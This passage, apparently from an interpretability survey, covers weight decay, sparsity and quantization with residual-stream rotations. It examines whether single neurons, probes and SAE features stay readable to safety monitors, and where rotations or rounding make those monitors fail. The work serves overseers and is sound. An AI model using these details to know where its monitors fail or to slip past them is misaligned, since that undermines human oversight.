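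To see how this can favor alignment, suppose a network has to pass on two features, x₁ and x₂, that are never negative. If each neuron reads and writes one feature with weight 1, the penalty is 2. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees makes the neurons compute 0.71(x₁ + x₂) and 0.71(x₂ − x₁). The ReLU sets the second value to zero whenever x₁ is larger than x₂, so the network needs a third neuron for 0.71(x₁ − x₂), which raises the penalty to 3.

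Without the ReLU, two rotated neurons would be enough and the penalty would still be 2. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) proves more generally that, in a two-layer linear network, the smallest penalty for a given overall matrix is its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Rotations don't change singular values, so weight decay pushes a linear network to use few directions, but not to align them with the axes.

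The same happens in attention layers, where the query and key matrices act only through their product. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) shows that the penalty pushes such products toward low rank. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that this took strong decay in a language model with a billion parameters. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key products, but the usual 0.1 left them with nearly full rank.

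### When the argument applies

The balancing step requires an activation function that doubles its output when its input doubles. ReLU does this, but GELU and SiLU do so only approximately. In a gated MLP, we can still double a neuron's row in W_up and halve its outgoing weights, so the argument covers those two sets of weights but not the gate.

The argument also describes a minimum of the penalized loss, which language models are unlikely to reach. AdamW doesn't minimize that loss, because it applies decay separately from the rescaled gradient. The weights settle where the decay cancels the rescaled gradient, which is generally not at the minimum of the penalized loss.

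A penalty on the number of neurons does not always penalize misalignment. Parhi and Nowak leave biases out of the penalty, and in the example above a bias can remove the advantage of alignment. If the features never exceed 1, adding 0.71 to the second rotated neuron keeps it from going negative, and an output bias can subtract what this adds to the output. Two rotated neurons are then enough again, at a penalty of 2.

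### Penalizing activity as well

That bias makes the neuron's values larger, so a penalty on large activations would discourage it. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, prove that under certain conditions such a penalty makes each neuron respond to only one underlying factor. They were trying to explain why single neurons in the brain often track one thing, such as an animal's location.

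Suppose two independent factors e₁ and e₂ each vary uniformly between −1 and 1. A neuron that represents e₁ alone needs a bias of 1 to stay nonnegative, and the average square of its value is 1.33. A neuron that represents 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ has the same variance but can fall to −1.4, so it needs a bias of 1.4, and its average square is 2.29. Mixing factors therefore increases the energy, which Whittington and colleagues define as the sum of the neurons' average squared values.

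Their main theorem covers networks that never see the factors directly, only mixtures of them. It requires that:

- the factors are independent, with mean zero, equal variance and the same symmetric range;
- each factor contributes to the observations along its own direction, and these directions are perpendicular and equally long;
- each neuron's value is a linear function of the factors plus a constant, and is never negative;
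- a linear readout of the neurons reproduces the observations exactly, and the sum of its squared weights is fixed.

In the lowest-energy networks of this kind, each neuron depends on at most one factor. Whittington and colleagues later corrected this theorem by requiring linearity and a fixed readout size, because the published version is false without them. Several neurons may share a factor, but a monitor could still read the factor from any one of them.

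The experiments replaced the fixed readout with a penalty on squared weights, which stops the network from shrinking its activations and enlarging its weights to compensate. They used small networks trained on mixtures of six independent factors. With all three constraints (nonnegative values, low activity and small weights), the hidden neurons separated the factors. When any one constraint was removed, the neurons mixed them.

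The result partly carried over to deeper networks. With five hidden ReLU layers, every layer separated the factors when the inputs were linear mixtures, but only the later layers did when the researchers cubed the inputs. They also trained variational autoencoders on pictures of simple 3D scenes. These models compress images into a few noisy numbers and then rebuild them. Stronger weight penalties led to better separation of the six factors that generated the pictures. This is direct evidence that the strength of weight decay can affect alignment, though only in small image models.

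Whittington and colleagues also modeled a rodent that has to track its location and nearby objects. Separate groups of neurons represented location and objects only if the objects moved between environments. If the objects always stayed in the same places, the theory predicts that individual neurons would respond to both. Features of text are rarely independent. Discussions of hacking often include computer code, for example, so by the same reasoning a neuron might respond to both hacking and code.

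### Sparsity and chance

In the same study, penalties that encouraged sparse activations did not separate the factors. The example with e₁ and e₂ suggests why. An L1 penalty on the factors themselves averages 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees lowers the average to 0.94, so the penalty slightly favors mixing. But for features that occur one at a time, the penalty favors the axes.

Lecomte et al. studied features of this second kind in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. They found that sparsity pressure can align every feature with a neuron and still leave some neurons with two unrelated features, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Their earlier post, *Incidental polysemanticity*, analyzes the mechanism in an autoencoder. Each input contains a single feature, the hidden layer has no activation function, and only an L1 penalty on the hidden activations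 privileges the neuron axes.

Every feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Let L be the length of a feature's weight vector. Training increases each weight at a rate proportional to (1 − L²) times its size, while the L1 penalty shrinks every weight at a constant rate λ. Weights larger than λ/(1 − L²) therefore grow and smaller ones shrink. If λ is 0.01, this threshold rises from 0.1 when L² is 0.9 to 0.2 when L² is 0.95. More weights fall below the threshold as training continues, until the feature has only one neuron left, usually the one with the largest initial weight.

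With m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them usually loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU on the output removes the interference and both features can stay. There are about n²/2 pairs among n features, so we should expect about n²/(4m) neurons with two features.

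Lecomte et al. trained the model with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the counts followed this formula, which predicts about 64 such neurons at the smallest size and 4 at the largest. Reducing the expected number below one would take more than 16,384 neurons. Widening a layer is therefore a much less effective remedy here than for superposition, which is unnecessary once the network has a neuron for every feature.

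A monitor could tell the two features apart by the sign of the neuron's value, but an alarm based on its absolute value would confuse them. Two features can share a neuron this way only if it can take large values of either sign, which is possible for SwiGLU neurons but not for ReLU neurons.

The toy model's assumptions limit how far the result applies. One reader of the post predicted that the effect would largely disappear if features often occurred together. Lecomte et al. agreed that the assumption matters, but said that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They also acknowledged that L1 penalties are uncommon and aren't the main reason modern networks have privileged bases. Their later paper finds that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that when a neuron in a trained model responds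 to two unrelated things, this alone doesn't reveal the cause.

### Forcing most weights to zero

A more drastic approach limits the number of nonzero weights. Unlike weight decay, this limit depends directly on the axes. If we rotate a two-by-two matrix with one nonzero entry by 45 degrees on both sides, all four entries become nonzero. The limit applies to every matrix that connects neurons with the residual stream, so it privileges both the neurons and the residual coordinates.

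In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each AdamW step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network, so the results don't come from sparse weights alone.

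They then tested each model on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss. Deleting a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, which confirms that the model relied on it.

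In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron was positive on any opening quote. Another was positive on double quotes and negative on single quotes. In a circuit for nested lists, a single residual coordinate encoded the nesting depth. The model computed this depth as an average over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute it and cause errors.

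A monitor could read such units directly, but some of them also responded to things outside the task. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units, though much less than in ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many individual weights in weight-sparse models also have understandable roles, far more than in ordinary models.

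Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicts text better and is easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think the method is unlikely ever to produce a model that competes with the best.

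### Decay on the largest singular values

*S2D* changes weight decay to reduce outliers. Ordinary decay shrinks all of a matrix's singular values by the same percentage. S2D adds a penalty on their cubes, which shrinks each value by an amount proportional to its square. The penalty therefore shrinks a singular value of 10 by ten times the percentage it shrinks a value of 1. S2D penalizes at most the top three singular values, and only in layers where they account for nearly all of the largest activation.

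The researchers tested S2D on SigLIP2, an image encoder trained with AdamW, and measured the hidden values of its MLP layers before the activation function, not the residual stream. After ordinary fine-tuning with AdamW, the largest value in layer 9 was 1,166. With S2D it was 615, and the model classified images just as accurately. Like ordinary decay, the penalty itself doesn't depend on the axes, so smaller outliers don't show that features have moved toward or away from the axes.

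Fine-tuning SigLIP2 with Muon also left large outliers, although Muon reduced outliers in language models that were trained with it from the start. SigLIP2 already had outliers from its AdamW training, so the results would be compatible if Muon helps to prevent outliers but does little to remove existing ones. An overseer should therefore ask which optimizer a developer used for pretraining, not just for the latest round of fine-tuning.

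*S2D* attributes the outliers to prolonged training with AdamW. Its evidence is that the outliers grew from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, three encoders with the same architecture, each trained more extensively than the last. The encoders also differ in their data and training objectives, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the optimizer or the length of training.

### Evidence from language models

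No study has yet varied weight decay alone in a large language model and measured how well features align with neurons. In the closest study, Han and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay. More decay generally made linear probes for sentiment and news topic more accurate at every layer. But rotating a layer doesn't change how accurate a linear probe can be, so the features could have become easier to separate without aligning any better with neurons.

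Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, varied weight decay in models with 6 billion parameters and measured how much performance the models lost when rounded to 8 bits. The loss was 1.36% with a decay of 0.001 and 0.09% with a decay of 0.1. They argue that outlier coordinates depend on training choices such as this one, rather than being an inevitable result of scale. A model can tolerate rounding whether or not its neurons are readable, so these results don't show whether weight decay affects readability.

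The models that Han and colleagues trained would suit the missing experiment, since within each group they differ only in weight decay.

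## Quantization and rotation before deployment

Developers often train a model in 16-bit numbers and then quantize it, rounding its weights and sometimes its activations to 8 or 4 bits so it takes less memory and runs faster. Outlier coordinates make this rounding much less accurate. A common remedy is to rotate the residual stream before quantizing, so a model may run with different residual axes from the ones overseers studied before its release.

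### How one large value spoils the rounding

A typical 4-bit scheme stores each value as a whole number from −7 to 7, with one step size shared by a group of values. The step has to be about a seventh of the largest value in the group for that value to fit.

Suppose an activation vector has 1,024 coordinates, one equal to 64 and the others drawn from a standard normal distribution. The quantization step is 64/7, or about 9.1, so any value below about 4.6 in size rounds to zero. All 1,023 ordinary coordinates nearly always round to zero, leaving the outlier as the only nonzero value.

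Now suppose we first rotate the vector with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size, in this case 1/32, and differ only in sign. The outlier adds 2 or −2 to every coordinate, and the ordinary values mix into new values that are still roughly standard normal. The largest coordinate is now about 5.2 and the step about 0.75, which gives a typical rounding error of 0.2. Rotating back recovers all 1,024 original values with errors of about that size. The total squared error falls from about 1,000 to about 50. (With a fully random rotation, the outlier's contributions vary in size, so the largest coordinate is about 7.6 and the gain is smaller.)

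Real models behave similarly. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, divided the largest value entering a layer by the root mean square of all the values. This ratio, which is 29 in the example, ranged from 7 to 47 in the models they tested without rotation and from 3.5 to 3.9 after a full rotation. Without rotation, the models were unusable with 4-bit activations.

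They also found that the damage came mainly from small values rounding to zero. Setting only those values to zero, without rounding the others, hurt the models' ability to retrieve information from their context as much as the full rounding did. Random noise of the same size did far less harm. A monitor that reads a unit after this kind of rounding would likewise read moderate values as exactly zero.

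Outliers became a practical concern in 2022 with LLM.int8(), a method by Tim Dettmers and colleagues that finds the outlier coordinates while the model runs, keeps them in 16 bits and rounds the rest to 8 bits. This leaves every unit on its own axis. Most later work took another route because handling a few coordinates separately means giving up the single dense matrix multiplication that makes low-precision hardware fast, according to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of 43 methods that transform a model before rounding it.

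### Rotations folded into the weights

*QuaRot* rotates and quantizes a trained model as follows:

1. Multiply the learned normalization scales into the weight matrices that follow them.
2. Choose a Hadamard matrix with random signs, Q, for the residual stream.
3. Apply Q to the embedding table and to every matrix that writes to the stream, and the inverse of Q to every matrix that reads from it.
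4. Add further rotations inside the attention and MLP layers.
5. Round the weights, and round the activations as the model runs.

Rotating the residual coordinates doesn't change the function the model computes; only the quantization that follows does. But in a model with 4,096 residual coordinates, coordinate 2,760 now holds a sum of all the old coordinates, each multiplied by 1/64 or −1/64, so an alarm set on coordinate 2,760 before the rotation no longer works.

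Linear probes and SAEs trained on the original stream also fail after the rotation. The direction a probe reads is now almost perpendicular to its feature's new direction. Anyone who knows Q can repair a probe or SAE by rotating its weights to match, and can recover an old coordinate as a weighted sum of the new ones.

An overseer who has both versions of the model can work out Q even if the developer doesn't publish it, because the rotated embedding table is the original table times Q. Any rounding of the tables would make the result approximate. An overseer with only the rotated version could train a new probe on labeled examples but couldn't locate the old coordinates.

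SpinQuant, a successor, learns the rotation instead of drawing it at random. Jokar compares published results for Llama-2-7B with weights, activations and stored attention keys and values all in 4 bits. The unquantized model has a perplexity of 5.47. With simple rounding, quantization raises perplexity to 83.12 when the coordinates are rescaled one by one, but to 8.56 when a Hadamard rotation is used. A better rounding method lowers the Hadamard result to 6.10, and SpinQuant reaches 5.96.

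A learned rotation is specific to one version of a model. In the experiments in *Activation Denoising* (2026), each model and bit width has its own learned rotation, so a 3-bit and a 4-bit version of the same model can have different residual axes. *OptRot*, by Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, learns a rotation from the weights alone by minimizing the sum of the fourth powers of the rotated weights. Since rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged, this comes close to minimizing their kurtosis.

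Some methods rotate the weights without changing the residual axes. QuIP# rotates each weight matrix before rounding it, then undoes the rotation every time the model uses the matrix. This takes more computation than folding a rotation into the weights, but a monitor on the residual stream can keep reading the same coordinates. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the developer folded the rotation into the residual stream, not just that they used one.

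### Rotations applied while the model runs

MLP neurons compute the same values as before, apart from rounding errors, because the matrices that feed them absorb the inverse of Q. Neuron 2,760, for example, still responds to the same inputs.

Neuron values can include outliers too, so QuaRot-style methods also rotate them, but only after the activation function. If h is the list of neuron values and H is a Hadamard matrix, the model computes Hh while it runs, rounds the result and multiplies it by an output matrix that already contains the inverse of H. A monitor has to read h before the rotation. The table shows where *QuaRot* places each rotation.

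| Values | Where the rotation happens | Effect on a monitor of single units |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Folded into the weights | Every coordinate changes |
| MLP neurons | At run time, just before the output matrix | None if the monitor reads them earlier |
| Attention values within each head | Folded into the weights | Every coordinate changes |
| Combined outputs of the attention heads | At run time, across heads | Heads mix after this step |
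| Queries and keys | At run time, after position encoding | None if the monitor reads them earlier |

In most current models, the rotation of queries and keys can't be folded into the weights. These models encode each token's position by rotating its query and key, after the weight matrices are applied, by an amount that depends on the position. This positional rotation would generally prevent a folded rotation from canceling out.

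A monitor can easily read the neurons at the wrong point. Researchers often record neuron values by attaching a function, called a hook, to the input of the output matrix. Sathyanarayanan and Xu describe a widely used software library, compressed-tensors, that attaches its run-time rotation in the same place. A monitor whose hook runs after the library's would read rotated values. The library's examples rotate neurons in blocks of 128, so a neuron with a value of 10 would raise or lower each of the 128 rotated values in its block by only about 0.9.

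Rotating neurons in blocks also removes outliers less completely than rotating them all together. The MLP layers of Qwen3-4B have 9,728 neurons, a width that the *QuaRot* code doesn't support, so Sathyanarayanan and Xu first rotated them in 19 blocks of 512. The largest value was still 7 times the root mean square, and rounding only these neurons to 4 bits raised perplexity from 7.35 to 10.3. Rotating all the neurons together, along with the usual rotations elsewhere in the model, reduced the 4-bit model's accuracy loss on trivia questions from 11.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

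### How widely developers use rotation

Rotation is routine in research on 4-bit models, and the main quantization toolkits offer it. The vLLM project's llm-compressor includes SpinQuant and QuIP, and NVIDIA's Model Optimizer includes a fast Hadamard transform. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can therefore produce a rotated version.

The large models that developers release in 4 bits mostly don't have a rotated residual stream. Jokar checked model cards and code in mid-2026:

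- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's 4-bit release have 4-bit expert weights and no rotation of those weights. (Experts are alternative MLP layers, of which the model uses a few for each token.)
- Qwen3-32B-AWQ rescales coordinates individually. This keeps each unit on its own axis but can change the size of its values, so a monitor may need a new threshold.
- Meta released one quantized model in two versions, one with SpinQuant rotations and one that relied on further training instead.
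- DeepSeek rotates queries and keys in the component that selects which earlier tokens to attend to.
- llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, by default rotates stored keys and values when it quantizes them and their size allows it.

The last two rotations don't affect residual coordinates or MLP neurons. Developers of closed models could be using any of these methods, and users would see no difference in the output.

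Newer number formats also reduce the need for rotation by giving each small group of values its own step size. MXFP4 uses groups of 32 and NVFP4 uses groups of 16. In the example with 1,024 coordinates, groups of 32 would limit the outlier's effect on rounding to the 31 other values in its group. Many developers avoid rounding the most sensitive parts of the model, or train the model to tolerate rounding.

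### Whether coarse formats favor particular axes

If a model trains with coarse rounding, the rounding grid might give the axes a special role. Elhage and colleagues found no sign of this in their 2023 experiments, but they tested only 16- and 32-bit formats. Developers now train with 4-bit grids, which are far coarser.

The direction of the effect is unclear. A grid with a shared step represents a vector poorly when it has one large value and many small ones that matter, which should discourage outliers. But the vector (64, 0, 0, …, 0) lies exactly on an axis and rounds with no error. Coarse rounding could therefore favor basis-aligned features if few are active at once and the other units are close to zero, while penalizing a constant outlier that shares a group with useful small values.

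Training methods also differ in the axes along which they round. According to Jokar, a 2023 method for training with 4-bit integers rotates weights and activations in blocks before rounding them, so its grid doesn't lie along the standard axes. NVIDIA's recipe for NVFP4 applies random Hadamard rotations only when computing weight gradients, because rotating elsewhere made the models worse. It therefore rounds activations in the forward pass along the standard axes. A 12-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 76.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 77.4% for one trained in 8 bits. These scores don't measure whether the model's features moved toward the axes.

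In quantization-aware training, the model computes with rounded weights, but the optimizer updates unrounded copies as if the rounding step weren't there. *FraQAT* (Morreale, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) reports that lowering the precision gradually from 32 to 4 bits reduces outliers in image generators. It explains that training shifts weights toward the values that rounding allows. It also cites earlier work in which models quantized below 4 bits developed different representations from the originals. If representations change in this way, an overseer can't assume that a unit has kept its meaning through such training, even without a rotation.

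However, training at low precision doesn't automatically remove outliers. *Bit-by-Bit* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models down to 2 bits and still had to treat outlier channels separately. It split each outlier channel into two copies, each with about half the weight, which kept the sum the same but shrank the range of weights.

None of these studies tested whether the format creates a preference for axes. Researchers could test this by training matched small models in 16, 8 and 4 bits, using an optimizer and normalization layers without preferred axes. In a second set of models, they would apply a fixed random rotation before each rounding step and undo it afterwards. If coarse rounding privileges a basis, features should line up with the standard axes in the first set and with the rotated axes in the second.

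### What quantization does to monitors' readings

The best evidence on probes covers only mild changes in precision. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes to detect sentiment or spam in the residual streams of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri then switched between 32-bit and two 16-bit number formats and varied how many texts were processed at once, which also affects rounding. When the probes read the end of a prompt, their accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual classifications changed.

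When the models generated text, 2.8% of the monitors' verdicts changed, mostly because rounding had changed what the models wrote. At most 0.15% of verdicts changed where the compared tokens matched, compared with 12.9% where they differed. An evaluation of how quantization affects monitors should therefore give the original and quantized models the same text to read.

Large activations in Gemma-3-4B exceeded 65,504, the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can represent. As a result, every activation recorded from the middle of the network onwards was invalid, and probes could not be used on those layers.

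SAE features seem much more fragile at lower precision. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of two models and applied the original SAEs to the same tokens before and after. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its values before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9. The table shows the percentage of active features that survived.

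| Bits per weight | Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 38.0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 14.5% |

Features with high peak values survived much more often. At 6 bits, 92% of the Gemma features in the top quarter by peak value survived, but only 5% of those in the bottom quarter did. A monitor built on a feature with a high peak value should therefore be more likely to keep working than one built on an average feature.

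The 4-bit figures are probably too pessimistic for released models. Duan used simple rounding with one step size for all the weights leading to an output, which is cruder than current 4-bit methods. A correlation of 0.8 may also be good enough for an alarm, although Duan doesn't count it as survival. The Gemma model's perplexity was 459 before rounding, or 46 with a different way of splitting the text, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 7.9 for Qwen3-4B on the same dataset. Different models' perplexities aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the Gemma model wasn't working normally in Duan's setup.

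*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) reports more favorable results for pruning, which sets weights to zero instead of rounding them. Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights in the attention and MLP layers of Gemma-2-2B, and the original SAEs still reconstructed the activations nearly as well as SAEs trained on the pruned model. But in Duan's experiments, removing 16% of the weights left only 39% of the features intact. Both results may be right, because the studies used different pruning methods and good overall reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature keeps its values. Gupte and colleagues did not test quantization.

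The evidence we have on MLP neurons consists only of counts. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) examined the first, middle and last layers of several models with up to 7 billion parameters, in 16, 8 and 4 bits. The share of neurons that stayed near zero on every input hardly changed between precisions. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, for example, it was 23.35% in 16 bits and 23.43% in 4 bits.

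The number of neurons that contributed strongly to a model's answers changed more, but in no consistent direction. When precision dropped from 16 to 4 bits, the number fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B and rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2. These totals could stay the same even if different neurons contributed strongly, so they don't show whether a particular neuron still responds to the same text.

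Overseers need to know how well a fixed monitor still works after 8- or 4-bit quantization, with and without rotation. Researchers could measure this by building monitors from single neurons, residual coordinates, linear probes and SAE features on a 16-bit model, then fixing their thresholds. They would run the same harmful and harmless texts through four other versions of the model: 8-bit, 4-bit, 4-bit with a folded rotation, and 16-bit with the same rotation but no further rounding. For each monitor, they would report how many harmful texts it still caught, how many false alarms it raised and how many verdicts changed.

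The rotated 16-bit version would separate the effect of rotation from that of rounding. In that version, neurons read before the run-time rotation should give almost the same values as in the original, and so should probes whose weights have been rotated to match. Monitors on single residual coordinates should fail. If the neurons or adjusted probes failed too, the monitoring software would most likely be reading the wrong point in the network.

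## Audits of neurons in trained language models

Controlled training runs can isolate a cause, but mostly in small models. Overseers have to work with the large models that developers release. Several groups have recently audited the finished weights of such models, testing whether individual MLP neurons affect the output and whether people can describe them.

### Finding the neurons behind one behavior

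Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to their subjects. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The researchers subtracted the logit of the wrong verb form from that of the correct one, and asked which neurons produce this difference.

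Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so changing each one separately and rerunning the model would take too long. Attribution methods estimate all the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's value between the two sentences by the gradient, but this is inaccurate when the effect isn't linear. Suppose the logit difference equals v², where v is a neuron's value, and v changes from 0 to 2. The true effect is 4, but the gradient at v = 2 is also 4, so the estimate is 2 × 4 = 8.

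The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the path from 0 to 2. The average is 2, which gives the correct effect of 4. Arora and colleagues approximated this average with ten backward passes through the network. They got better results from a method called RelP, which needs only one pass because it computes gradients as if the model were simpler:

- It treats attention weights, and the number that RMSNorm divides by, as constants.
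- SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. RelP treats that number as a constant too.
- Where the model multiplies two values, RelP halves the gradient, since otherwise each value would get full credit for the product.

In the example, v² is v times itself, so RelP halves the gradient from 4 to 2 and arrives at the correct effect.

The researchers then tested the highest-scoring neurons in the unmodified model. They set all the other neurons to their average values and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb. They also set only the selected neurons to their averages and checked whether the preference disappeared. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 passed both tests almost perfectly. These counts treat one neuron at two word positions as two. Circuits built from SAE features were about the same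 size.

Circuits built from the MLP layers' outputs, the numbers that each layer adds to the residual stream, had to be about 100 times larger. This is probably because a neuron's output vector can point in any direction, so one active neuron can change all 4,096 output coordinates. Earlier studies compared SAEs with these outputs, which made the model's own units look much less useful than they are.

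Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better than output coordinates because the activation function privileges the neuron axes. The comparison supports this but doesn't isolate the activation function's effect, because each layer also has more neurons (14,336) than output coordinates (4,096). A cleaner test would randomly rotate the neuron values and search for circuits among the rotated values. If the neuron axes are privileged, those circuits should be much larger than the ones found among the original values.

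An explanation that involves few neurons can still be complicated. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the behavior.

### From causal effects to meaning

Arora and colleagues also studied questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. For this question, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. The 23 neurons fell into six groups, including a "Texas" group and a "say a capital" group. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

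These experiments show that some neurons have clear roles, but not how readable a typical neuron is, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions.

A neuron can also affect an answer without carrying any information specific to the question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that helped it answer multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, this result makes the neurons Yavuz found part of the mechanism for answering these questions.

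But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the answers hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. The model depended on this signal, but a monitor couldn't use it to learn which city the question was about. Comparing against random neurons is therefore not enough of a control, and researchers should also swap in values from other inputs.

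This problem affects the subject-verb circuits less. Their attribution scores depend on how much a neuron's activation changes between two sentences, so a constant neuron scores zero. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues instead compared each neuron's activation with zero, which lets constant neurons score highly. However, suppressing the Texas group led the model to name other states' capitals, and removing a generic signal would probably not have such a specific effect.

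Yavuz's second experiment built on an example from Cammarata's essay. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to the film changes the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.91. Yavuz wrote similar two-step questions for three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, then selected 12 neurons for each question and set them to the values they take when the model answers only the first step, such as naming the film's main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

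Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, 4 to 8 of the 12 neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This happened more often when the model was less confident initially. So even when a neuron can change an answer, other neurons may also carry the information behind it, and an overseer who watches only that neuron could miss cases where the model relies on the others.

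### How many neurons a prediction needs

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire looked at how much of a network matters for text in general. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router chooses the experts for each token. In each layer, the chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

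For a model with a loss of 2, that rise would increase perplexity by about 6%. The damage is modest on average but could be much larger on rare kinds of text. Most weak activations evidently contribute little to ordinary predictions, but this doesn't establish whether they matter for a rare, dangerous behavior.

After a random rotation, the 4,096 values would look approximately Gaussian. The largest 7.8% of Gaussian values hold only about 38% of the total squared size, so by this rough calculation the same cut in these random axes would remove about 62%. If the real neuron values are more concentrated than Gaussian ones, the loss should then rise by much more than 2.9%. Measuring both increases would show how much of this sparsity comes from the neuron axes.

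*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports more complicated results from a similar test on 23 open models. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose because the total grew 36-fold.

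| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from the test's limit, which allows the loss to rise by 2.9%. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute rise, such as 0.058 for a loss of 2 compared with 0.087 for a loss of 3. A fixed absolute limit would probably give a smaller increase, though it seems unlikely to remove a 20-fold one.

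Explaining everything that contributes to a prediction is harder in a larger model, even if each neuron is readable. An overseer who only wants to monitor one kind of content needs just one or a few reliable neurons, so the total number of neurons matters much less.

The Goodfire figure also leaves out the shared expert, which processes every token and was left intact by Tigges and colleagues. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. (A shared expert with 512 neurons would give this figure, since 320 + 512 is 18% of 4,608.) When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit. The model is still sparse by this count, but less so than by the original one.

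The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. An expert neuron has a value only on tokens that the router sends to its expert, so it can look selective without distinguishing those tokens from the rest. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of with the router. The neurons looked almost as selective on these groups. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

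### How well descriptions predict neurons

Sparse neurons could still be impossible to describe. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a judge model used a neuron's description to decide whether the neuron would activate anywhere in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

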